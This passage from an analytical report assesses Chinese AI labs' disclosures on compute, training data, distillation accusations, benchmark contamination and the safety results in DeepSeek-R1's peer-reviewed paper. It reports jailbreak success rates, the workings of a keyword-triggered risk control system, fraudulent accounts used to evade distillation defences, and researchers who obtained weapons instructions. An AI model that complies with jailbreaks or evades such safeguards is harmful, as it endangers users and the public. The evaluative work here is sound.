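| Baidu ERNIE 4.5 | 47B | – | 2,016 H800 | – | – |
| StepFun Step-3 | 38B | over 20T | – | – | over 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| MiniMax-M1 | 46B | 7.5T added to an earlier model | 512 H800 | 258,048, reinforcement learning only | 2.1 × 10²⁴ for the added tokens |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 5B | – | – | 2.1M | – |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | – | 30.84M | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
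| Apertus-70B | 70B | 15T | 4,096 H200 | about 6M | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

MiniMax's chip-hours are 512 chips multiplied by three weeks. The corresponding cost of $0.53 million covers only reinforcement learning, so it is comparable to R1's $294,000, not V3's $5.6 million.

The V4 report discloses less about training compute and cost than V3's did. Its chapters on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training run to dozens of pages but give no chip count, GPU hours or cost. DeepSeek tested one piece of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but the speed gains it reports are for running the model, so they don't reveal which chips trained it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* first says that the model "probably" still relied on Nvidia chips, but later states this as fact. An assessor should treat the claim as only probable.

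V4's pre-training cost can still be roughly estimated. If each chip did as much computation per hour as in V3's training, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. V4-Flash's would have taken about 2 million hours, or $4 million. These are outside estimates that assume H800s, which DeepSeek hasn't said it used for V4, and anyone who quotes them should say so.

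The formula also works for other Chinese labs' models when both inputs are public. It gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 (32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens), 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the largest Qwen3 model (22 billion, 36 trillion) and 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5 (40 billion, 28.5 trillion). All three labs have since released newer models. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10²⁵ after about 16 trillion tokens. If it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it would reach 2 × 10²⁵, far enough above 10²⁵ that the method's error would not bring it below. The formula can't be applied to Qwen3.8-Max because Alibaba announced its total parameter count (2.4 trillion) but not its active count.

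Hardware figures in third-party papers need checking because some are assumptions that readers could mistake for disclosures by the lab. For example, *Dion3* models Kimi K2's training on 2,048 H100s, which combines the size of V3's cluster with a more powerful chip. Moonshot reported using H800s.

### Why labs stay silent

DeepSeek gives no reason in those chapters for dropping the figures. The most common explanation is export controls. US rules barred Nvidia from selling A100s and H100s to China in October 2022, and were extended to the H800 in 2023. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A few months later, in the R1 supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments on a smaller model. Owning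 them doesn't prove a breach, since a company could have bought them before October 2022, but the episode shows that even a brief disclosure about hardware can attract a lot of attention.

ChinaTalk writes that other Chinese labs rely on smuggled chips and on Nvidia computing rented abroad, but doesn't name the labs in that passage. Such a lab would have an obvious reason to leave its chips out of a report, though a lab with nothing to hide might also omit them to avoid a dispute over them. Export controls can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek published how many H800 hours it used to train V3 more than a year after the United States had banned the sale of H800s to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also been open about the shortage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money has never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are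 the problem".

Competition is the other common reason for not disclosing training compute, and OpenAI cited it for GPT-4. A rival that knows a model's compute can judge how much of its performance came from better methods.

### Company accounts as a second source

Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which requires them to publish audited accounts. The accounts provide a check that doesn't depend on what a lab's engineers choose to report. Dividing a year's spending on rented computing by an assumed hourly price gives a rough ceiling on the GPU hours the company could have rented.

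The accounts include spending that the GPU-hour figures leave out, such as failed runs and unreleased models, so they can't show the cost of any one model. The line for computing may also include the cost of serving customers, and the company may own chips whose cost appears elsewhere as depreciation. A lab's claim of a cheap training run can be true even if its accounts show heavy spending on computing, just as V3's reported training cost is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips.

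### Western developers

Most Western developers of closed models also withhold training compute, and usually the inputs to the formula, so outsiders have to base their estimates on guesses. V4-Pro's developer does not state a total either, but its report gives enough information to estimate pre-training compute to within perhaps 10%.

The Western exceptions are mostly open-weight releases. Meta published both GPU hours and FLOP for Llama 3.1. OpenAI gave 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b, but readers can't check that figure against the formula without a token count. Apertus, a public Swiss project, has a full row in the table. Its 6 million GPU hours imply about 290 trillion operations per chip per second, not far below the rates for V3 and Llama.

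## Checking what is said about training data

The easiest fact to find about a model's training data is the token count, which is also used to estimate compute. The count doesn't show what kinds of text the developer used, where the text came from, what rights the developer had to it, or how much of it other models generated. Each of these needs its own entry, because a lab can disclose one without disclosing the others.

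The table compares V4 and R1 with Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba has since released newer models, but its Qwen3 report of May 2025 is unusually explicit about text written by models.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 32T tokens (Flash), 33T (Pro) | 14.8T tokens for the base model, then about 805,000 fine-tuning examples | 36T tokens |
| Kinds | Web pages, code, maths, long documents, agent data | Web pages and e-books, then mostly maths and code | Code, science, books, synthetic text and more, in 119 languages |
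| Sources | None named | None named for the base model; Codeforces, AtCoder and GitHub for some code problems | None named for pre-training |
| Rights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Written by models | No share given | None added on purpose in pre-training; most of the fine-tuning examples | Trillions of tokens, from Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 models |

*DeepSeek-V4* has two paragraphs on how DeepSeek built the pre-training data. DeepSeek started from V3's data and added more long documents, more languages and, partway through training, examples of agents at work, but it doesn't give the proportions. It also removed mass-produced and templated web pages to avoid model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train on other models' output. This filter should catch a content farm, but probably not a single chatbot answer pasted into a forum. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*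 (2026), a model card for a later version that NVIDIA hosts, lists the methods for collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA filled in the card, so this isn't a statement by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has a general statement about its rights to training data on its website, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes. According to the statement, DeepSeek uses publicly available information and data from outside providers under signed agreements, but it names no provider. CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek credit on 5 of 20 data indicators, for the amount of data, the methods and purposes of its cleaning, and the sources and purposes of its synthetic data. DeepSeek got no credit for its web crawler. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on GitHub and received no reply, and website owners can't block that crawler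 specifically without its name.

### R1's data

DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1, mostly in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Guo and colleagues write that the base model was trained only on "plain web pages and e-books". For reinforcement learning, they list 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general prompts. The coding figure is ambiguous because the accompanying text describes 17,000 competition problems "along with" 8,000 bug-fixing tasks.

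The supplement also names some sources. The bug-fixing tasks come from GitHub, and DeepSeek collected 5,151 competition problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites. Even if all of these contest problems were used for reinforcement learning, more than half of the 17,000 competition problems would have no named source.

The fine-tuning set has 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them on maths or code. DeepSeek made the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples by having a partly trained R1 answer each question several times and keeping only the correct answers. Some of the other examples come from V3's fine-tuning data.

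In the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher in AI governance argues that this is still far too little. The researcher objects that the paper's main text covers the data in a single sentence, and that the supplement counts the maths and code problems but omits where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, whether it is biased and whether there are copyright issues.

That criticism is too harsh on the post-training data, since the supplement names three sites and explains how DeepSeek generated and filtered its examples. It is fair for the pre-training data, which is much larger. At the published average of 5,355 tokens each, the fine-tuning examples total 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the base model's training data. The complaint about copyright applies to both kinds of data. DeepSeek doesn't say whether "e-books" means licensed books, books out of copyright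 or pirated ones.

### The distillation dispute

Labs routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it merged V4's specialist models. The dispute is over whether Chinese labs also trained on the outputs of American models, in violation of their developers' terms of use.

The dispute over training data began with R1. According to Scientific American, the press reported in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to train the model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence of this but didn't publish any.

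DeepSeek answered that September in documents released with the *Nature* paper. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, it acknowledged that some web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It added that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training.

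The dates limit what that admission can explain. DeepSeek puts the base model's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, and OpenAI didn't release o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024. Web pages could have passed on ordinary ChatGPT answers, but not o1's. If R1 did copy o1, it did so in post-training, and DeepSeek denies copying at that stage.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the denial was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought that other labs' replications showed the recipe to be good enough without OpenAI's outputs. I find this persuasive evidence that DeepSeek didn't need the outputs, but it could still have used them.

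The accusations of 2026 are broader. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. Just Security adds that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said it named Moonshot partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic said it caught that campaign before MiniMax had released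 the model it was training. That leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, so the total is a poor measure of DeepSeek's activity.

Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law". In the passage Fortune quotes, Anthropic alleges only a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

In an April 2026 memo described by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then also made the charge, naming China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. He argued that such campaigns let them sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony for a House hearing that Google and xAI had made similar accusations, and that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used "external data" to improve R1. If he meant the R1 paper,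 this is weak support for the charge, because the reasoning examples described there came from DeepSeek's own models.

Anthropic's evidence is the most specific of these, but Anthropic holds the logs and competes with the companies it accuses. If accurate, the evidence shows that people at the three labs collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but it does not show which released models they trained on those answers.

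The published token counts would not reveal it either. Sixteen million exchanges would total about 86 billion tokens if each were as long as one of R1's fine-tuning examples. That is less than 0.3% of V4-Pro's pre-training data, but it is about 20 times as many examples as R1's whole fine-tuning set, which is plenty to change how a model reasons or writes code.

I think Just Security goes too far in concluding that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". Distillation can improve a model's answers for a given amount of training, but it doesn't reduce the chip-hours needed to process 14.8 trillion tokens. V3's small number of active parameters did reduce them.

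DeepSeek's denial to the referees does not address the later charges, since it came five months before them and concerned only R1 and OpenAI. The V4 report, which appeared about two months after the charges, describes how DeepSeek trained the specialists without identifying who or what wrote the examples they started from. An assessor should record each lab's replies separately and note which model each reply covers.

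### Records that could settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a record of which person or model wrote each fine-tuning example, when, and in response to what prompt. For pre-training data, a list of web domains with crawl dates would let outsiders sample the pages and estimate how much of the text came from chatbots.

Such records could more easily show that a lab used a rival's outputs than that it didn't, because the lab could leave out the examples that came from the rival. A better test would be for Anthropic to give the suspicious exchanges to an independent auditor and for the accused lab to give the auditor its fine-tuning data. The auditor could then look for matches without either company having to publish anything. The auditor would still need some assurance that the data was complete, for instance from repeating a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and comparing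 the result with the next checkpoint.

### Benchmark contamination

Training data also affects how much readers can trust a model's scores. If a benchmark's questions or answers were in the data, the model may have memorised them, and a high score no longer shows that it can solve new problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it often happens by accident because people post test questions online.

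The usual defence is to search the training data for overlaps. DeepSeek's filter for R1 removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or tokens (a "10-gram") with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts from the pre-training data.

A filter like this misses reworded problems. For example, a test might include the question "How many positive integers less than 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" A web page with the wording "Count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are multiples of 3 or of 5" contains the same problem but has no ten-word match with the test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated.

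Comparing dates is a stronger check, since a model can't have memorised a test written after its training data was collected. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, held before the base model's July 2024 cutoff, and 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, held after it. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but a model that depended on memorised answers should have done far worse on the second. DeepSeek also says its maths problems for post-training all came from competitions before 2023, so neither exam should have been in the data used at that stage.

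DeepSeek evaluated V4 on some very recent tests, including programming contests from May to November 2025 and a maths competition from February 2026. But in its passage on the training data, DeepSeek gives no cutoff date and describes no contamination filter, beyond remarking that it largely kept V3's processing. Readers therefore can't confirm that the tests are newer than the training data.

A lab that has properly checked its training data for benchmark questions will state the matching rule, the training stages it covered, how much text it removed and the date when the data ends. It may also rescore the model without the suspect questions. Meta's Llama 3 report did something similar, estimating how much contamination had raised the score on each benchmark.

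### Western practice

American developers of closed models disclose no more about their data sources than DeepSeek does, and less about how much data they used. OpenAI's GPT-4 report mentions publicly available data and data licensed from others. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 also mentions material from paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and text generated by Anthropic's own models. Neither document gives a token count or names a website, though EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for models they offer in the EU.

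Court cases sometimes reveal what a developer's own reports leave out. In 2025 a US judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, which its model cards had not disclosed. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

At the other extreme, the Allen Institute lets anyone download and search the data behind OLMo 3, so critics can check it for chatbot text or test questions. The Swiss project Apertus says it used only public data and applied websites' current opt-outs to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published anything comparable for the models in the table.

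## What peer review added to the DeepSeek-R1 paper

DeepSeek published no safety results for R1 for almost eight months after releasing it. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* covers training, benchmarks and failed experiments, and mentions safety only in passing. It says that the last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, in both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The only measured effect of safety training it reports is a lower score on a test of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, mainly because safety training had made it refuse some questions. DeepSeek estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%. An assessor that spring could have recorded that the lab did some safety training, but not whether it worked.

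*Nature* published the reviewed paper on 17 September 2025. Its supplement includes a safety report of about eleven pages.

### What the referees asked for

DeepSeek submitted the paper on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after releasing the model, and *Nature* accepted it in July. The eight referees included Yarin Gal of Oxford, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face. Tunstall had helped start Open R1, an attempt to reproduce the model, so he already knew what the preprint left out. Yu Wu, DeepSeek's head of LLM alignment, handled the correspondence with the referees, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). *Nature* published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies with the paper.

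Scientific American reported that the team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The preprint, for example, describes an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero broke off a solution to reconsider it, and praises the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. The supplement also gave the first figures on data and on the $294,000 training cost.

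The long review also allowed another check for memorised answers, using the second 2025 AIME, which took place in February, after R1's release. Guo and colleagues report that R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1 and 13% for GPT-4o. R1's scores on the older benchmarks are the same in both versions of the paper, but R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME is 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in the supplement.

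Some gaps remained after peer review. DeepSeek still hasn't released the full training data. According to *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, reviewers also pointed out that DeepSeek gave no estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. The published paper acknowledges that further fine-tuning can weaken a public model's safeguards, but none of the five parts of the safety report measures how much. Because anyone can download and retrain R1, this may be the most important result missing from the paper.

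### The risk control system

DeepSeek reports many of R1's results both with and without its "risk control system", software that runs alongside the model in DeepSeek's own service. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to V3 with instructions to check them against eleven standards. V3's output determines whether the system retracts the exchange.

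DeepSeek printed those instructions in full. Many of the standards, such as those on hate speech, weapons, self-harm and private data, would be familiar to a Western developer. Others are broader. Answers must comply with local policies, and they must not predict a stock market crash within the next six months or explain how to get around network restrictions. A refusal by this system therefore doesn't always mean that it prevented harm. The system also depends heavily on its keyword list, because V3 reviews only exchanges that match something on it. DeepSeek describes the list but doesn't print it.

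### Results on public benchmarks

DeepSeek compared R1 and V3 with four other models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It used six public benchmarks:

- Simple Safety Tests: plainly dangerous requests, for example about scams, child abuse or suicide.
- BBQ: social bias in answers to questions.
- Anthropic Red Team: attacks that people wrote in an earlier Anthropic project.
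- XSTest: harmful requests, plus harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse.
- Do-Not-Answer: requests that a model should decline, across 61 types of risk.
- HarmBench: harmful requests that include copyright violations.

The scores for the first four came from HELM, an independent testing project at Stanford, as of April 2025. DeepSeek ran the other two itself. For HarmBench, it used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the usual small model, which it found unreliable, so its HarmBench scores are not comparable with those in other papers.

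R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5% on the first five benchmarks, close to its rivals' scores. On HarmBench, it scored 89.3% with risk control and 35.0% without. DeepSeek gives both figures only for HarmBench, so that benchmark accounts for the entire difference between R1's two averages, 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without. The first average is slightly better than o1's and GPT-4o's, but the second is the worst in the comparison.

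Some press coverage missed this distinction. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests, which is true of R1 only with the risk control system.

DeepSeek attributes R1's HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Such questions can explain only part of the result. HarmBench's text set has 400 requests, of which 100 concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the whole set, R1 failed 260 requests, including at least 160 of the 300 that don't concern copyright.

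Some of the failures were in R1's reasoning, which users can read. The score without risk control rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when the judge evaluated only the final answers. In many cases, R1 evidently produced harmful material in its reasoning but gave an acceptable final answer, even though DeepSeek had designed the harmlessness reward to cover both.

### Results on DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek also wrote its own test set. It divided safety problems into 28 types under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. Staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each type and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek counts an answer as safe if it engages with the question and warns the user about the risks, and prefers such answers to refusals.

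The table gives the main results in percent. Higher is better for the benchmark and language scores, and lower is better for unsafe answers. A dash means DeepSeek did not report the test for that model. The value 85.9 appears three times by coincidence.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six benchmarks | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks | Score in 50 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
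| R1 alone | 35.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 74.2 |
| R1 with risk control | 89.3 | 95.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| V3 alone | 67.0 | 91.5 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 75.3 |
| V3 with risk control | 96.0 | 96.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 75.2 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 88.3 |

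On direct questions, R1 without risk control gave an unsafe answer about a quarter of the time, more often than any other model. With risk control, the unsafe rate fell to 8.5%, while refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek places that version in the same tier as o1 and Claude. The three models are within about two points of one another, but differences this small mean little because GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones in only a little over 95% of the sampled cases. The gap between R1 without risk control and Qwen2.5 is over 11 points, which is harder to attribute to labeling errors.

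DeepSeek also writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour. With risk control, 6.6% of its answers in that category were unsafe. Without it, 28.9% were, the category's worst result in the comparison. R1's unsafe rates were even higher on harmful behaviour, at 32.5% without risk control and 13.0% with it.

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the same questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. R1's unsafe rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* described R1's rate as up to three times higher than those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about right for most of them. R1's rate is 2.8 times GPT-4o's, 2.9 times Qwen2.5's and 3.3 times Claude's, but seven times that of o1, the only other reasoning model in the test.

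DeepSeek argues in its defence that its rivals' figures reflect any external safeguards their developers run, while R1's 85.9% is for the model alone. It adds that open models face a harder jailbreak problem because people who run them locally have no such safeguards. This is a fair objection to comparing R1 alone with o1 or Claude, but it doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5, another open model, whose rate is about the same as GPT-4o's.

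V3 without external safeguards is the most useful comparison, because R1 was also tested without them and has the same developer and base model. V3's jailbreak rate was 36.4%. Something in R1's post-training seems to have made the model much easier to jailbreak, but the supplement contains no explanation. Perhaps a model trained to work persistently towards an answer also persists when the request is harmful.

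With risk control, R1 had an unsafe rate of 4.3% under jailbreaks, lower than any rival's, because it refused 87.3% of the time. That refusal rate is acceptable when the questions are hostile, but this test can't measure how often the same system would block an innocent user who happened to use a listed word.

The language test used 9,330 questions, made by translating the original set into 50 languages, with only part of the set translated for the less common ones. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. Under this scoring, a program that refused every question would get 80%, more than R1 without risk control (74.2%) or GPT-4o (75.2%). DeepSeek calls R1's result moderate and notes that the model scored at least 60% in every language. Its lowest score without risk control was 66.8%, in Vietnamese. V3 without risk control scored as low as 50.4%, in Somali,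 and GPT-4o as low as 51.0%, in Tibetan.

None of these tests is a dangerous-capability evaluation, since they measure only how often R1 complied with harmful requests.

### The model and the service

The risk control system is part of DeepSeek's service. People who download R1's weights get the model without it, as shown in the first row of the table, and so do customers of any other company that hosts R1 without adding safeguards. DeepSeek says this and recommends that developers build a similar system. They can copy the instructions DeepSeek gives V3, but they have to write their own keyword list and pay for a second model to do the reviewing.

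By the time DeepSeek published the safety results, most people using R1 were running it without the company's risk control. Scientific American reported that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025. DeepSeek had moved its own service to the newer V3.1 in August, so the figures for R1 with risk control described a product it no longer offered, though anyone could still download the weights.

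An assessor should cite the two sets of figures for different purposes. The figures with risk control are evidence about DeepSeek's app and API in early 2025. A hospital or software company that wants to run R1 on its own machines needs the figures without risk control, and should treat the first set as an indication of what extra safeguards might achieve.

### Praise and criticism

Tunstall called the review "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American, and argued that it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks without a norm of publishing much of this process. Huan Sun thought other firms should follow. Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand".

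The safety report deserves some of that praise. DeepSeek could have published only the flattering averages, but it also included the 85.9% jailbreak rate and its own results from HarmBench, the public benchmark on which R1 scored worst.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a governance researcher, calls the evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests are static, while real attackers look for new ways in. The jailbreak test partly answers this objection because it simulates attacks, but it uses a fixed collection of them, and a determined attacker would change tactics after each failure. This limitation hardly matters for R1 alone, because the fixed collection already succeeded most of the time. It matters a great deal for the 4.3% figure, which measures the risk control system against prompts DeepSeek had collected and should be read as a minimum.

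Researchers at China Media Project write that they easily got DeepSeek to give accurate instructions for making several weapons and poisons, and that their tests on the company's website, where the risk control system was presumably running, were "hardly encouraging". They report no success rate, so a few harmful answers could be compatible with 4.3%. They call the model R1, but their post mentions events of November 2025, months after DeepSeek had replaced R1 on its own service, so their result is better evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards in general than about the system in the paper.

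The governance researcher also complains that the paper never discusses who is responsible if the model produces harmful content. DeepSeek advises deployers of R1 to build a similar risk control system, which leaves much of the practical work to them but doesn't establish who is liable if they ignore the advice.

### What a journal can do after release

The most serious limitation of the peer review is its timing. Users downloaded R1 eleven million times before the safety report appeared, and the referees had no power to delay any of those downloads. At least some of the testing also came after the release. The report compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched on 24 February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 and submitted the paper. DeepSeek may have tested R1 privately in January, since it says it built its own test set to monitor the safety of its models, but it can't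 have used the published comparison when it decided to release R1.

People already had copies of R1 when the paper was reviewed, so DeepSeek could correct the paper's description of the model but not those copies. They also don't include the system that DeepSeek offered as its remedy for jailbreaks.

Referees also mainly judge what authors show them. They could download R1 and try it, but they couldn't inspect the full training data or check how DeepSeek had chosen its 2,232 jailbreak prompts. They also missed some mistakes. The supplement's text swaps the refusal rates of R1 and o1 under jailbreaks, and states that every model gave more unsafe answers and more refusals when attacked. In DeepSeek's table, R1 alone refused less often under attack, and R1 with risk control gave fewer unsafe answers. These errors are small, but they are a reason to quote the tables instead of the text.

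No later frontier model, Chinese or Western, seems to have gone through a comparable review. Journals do publish papers on more specialised AI systems, such as Google's medical model Med-PaLM in 2023. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release their own system cards for their flagship models, and Moonshot published the Kimi K3 report itself. DeepSeek did not follow its own precedent with V4, whose report has no safety section. It did commission an outside assessment of V4-Pro from Concordia AI, but this was not peer review and, like the peer-reviewed R1 paper, it came out months after people could download the model.

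A lab could avoid much of the delay by including safety tests in its preprint. Before January 2025, DeepSeek could have run most of the safety tests that *Nature*'s referees later obtained. The referees could then have spent the review checking the results, and people downloading R1 would have known from the first day how poorly it resisted jailbreaks.

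## Counting published safety-test results

R1's safety report came eight months late, but most Chinese models have no published safety results. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis counted the results it could find for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies (the ten developers introduced earlier, except Xiaomi). The table uses figures from the Reuters report in The Indian Express, with the second and third rows calculated by subtraction.

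| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Something in between | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Reuters doesn't explain the 13 releases in the third row. Their developers probably made safety statements too general to count, or gave results that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a single model. Counting all 13 as results would hardly change the conclusion, since the total would be 44 releases, or 5.1%.

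### What counted as a result

According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, the researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

General claims did not count as published results. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document on how its models work that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk, but it gives no results there for any particular model. On the checklist, this counts as a test that the developer mentioned without publishing the outcome.

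The definition has a strict rule for matching a result to a model, but it requires only one benchmark score. R1's eleven-page supplement would count the same as a single row in a table. The 3.6% total therefore overstates how many releases came with anything like a Western system card.

A search of release documents could also miss safety-test results that a developer puts in a separate paper or on a web page it updates after launch.

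### How the unit changes the percentage

Suppose a lab releases a model in twenty sizes and publishes jailbreak results only for the largest. SemiAnalysis did not count the largest model's result for the other sizes, so this lab would score 1 out of 20, or 5%. A second lab that releases one model and publishes results from the same test would score 100%, even though both labs have published the same amount of safety information.

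In June 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2 in five sizes, each with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. It published safety results for only the largest instruction model. That is 1 of 10 models, or 1 of 5 if base versions don't count. Alibaba also released compressed copies for smaller computers, and counting those separately would lower the share.

DeepSeek's V4 family shows the same problem with dates. Willison lists the April releases of V4-Pro and V4-Flash, then V4-Flash-0731 and V4-Pro-0813, which makes four finished versions in under four months. The two base versions from April bring the total to six sets of weights, so "DeepSeek V4" could reasonably be counted as one release, four or six.

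Concordia AI's comparison of V4-Pro versions showed why results from one version shouldn't be extended to another, and smaller models in a family can differ from the flagship even more. Someone who plans to run a small model therefore needs a result for that model. But for judging how open a company is, a count by family would be at least as informative, and it could give a very different number. If the 857 releases belonged to families of ten, and each of the 31 results came from a different family, 36% of families would have a result. The family size is invented, but the example shows that the 3.6% figure is weak evidence about companies' habits.

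Removing research models makes much less difference. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models. Even if all 31 results were for product models, the share would rise only to 4.2%.

The long period is a bigger limitation. A single percentage for 2021 to 2026 can't show whether disclosure has improved. If a company began publishing results for every model in 2026, years of earlier releases without results would still lower its percentage.

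According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking, because companies differ in how they name versions and sizes. Neither Arab48 nor Reuters published the percentages. Interpreting them would also require knowing the number of releases behind each one, because a company could halve its percentage by releasing twice as many sizes, without withholding any test results.

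### Checking the reports by hand

For a decision about one lab, it is better to search all the documents for its main models, including the launch post, model card, technical report and any supplement, since a result may appear in only one of them. Useful search terms include "jailbreak", "red team", "refusal", "toxicity" and "harmless". "Safe" produces false matches because "safetensors" is a common file format for weights. In Chinese documents, 安全 can mean either safety or security, so a match may be about protecting servers.

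The publication date of a safety result matters as much as the result. Hugging Face keeps an edit history for each model card, which can show whether a developer added a safety table on launch day or three months later.

The table shows the results of this check for documents from six Chinese developers and, for comparison, two American releases. "None" means the document contains no safety result.

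| Developer | Document | Safety result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 supplement, September 2025 | Six public benchmarks and DeepSeek's own tests | Almost eight months after launch |
| DeepSeek | V4 report, April 2026 | None | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 launch post, June 2024 | Harmful answers in four categories | At launch |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 report, May 2025 | None | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 report, July 2025 | Simulated attacks of five kinds | Weeks after launch |
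| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro announcement, October 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | At launch |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 report, August 2025 | One multiple-choice benchmark | Under two weeks after launch |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 report, February 2026 | None, apart from a hacking benchmark presented as a skill | – |
| MiniMax | M1 report, June 2025 | None | – |
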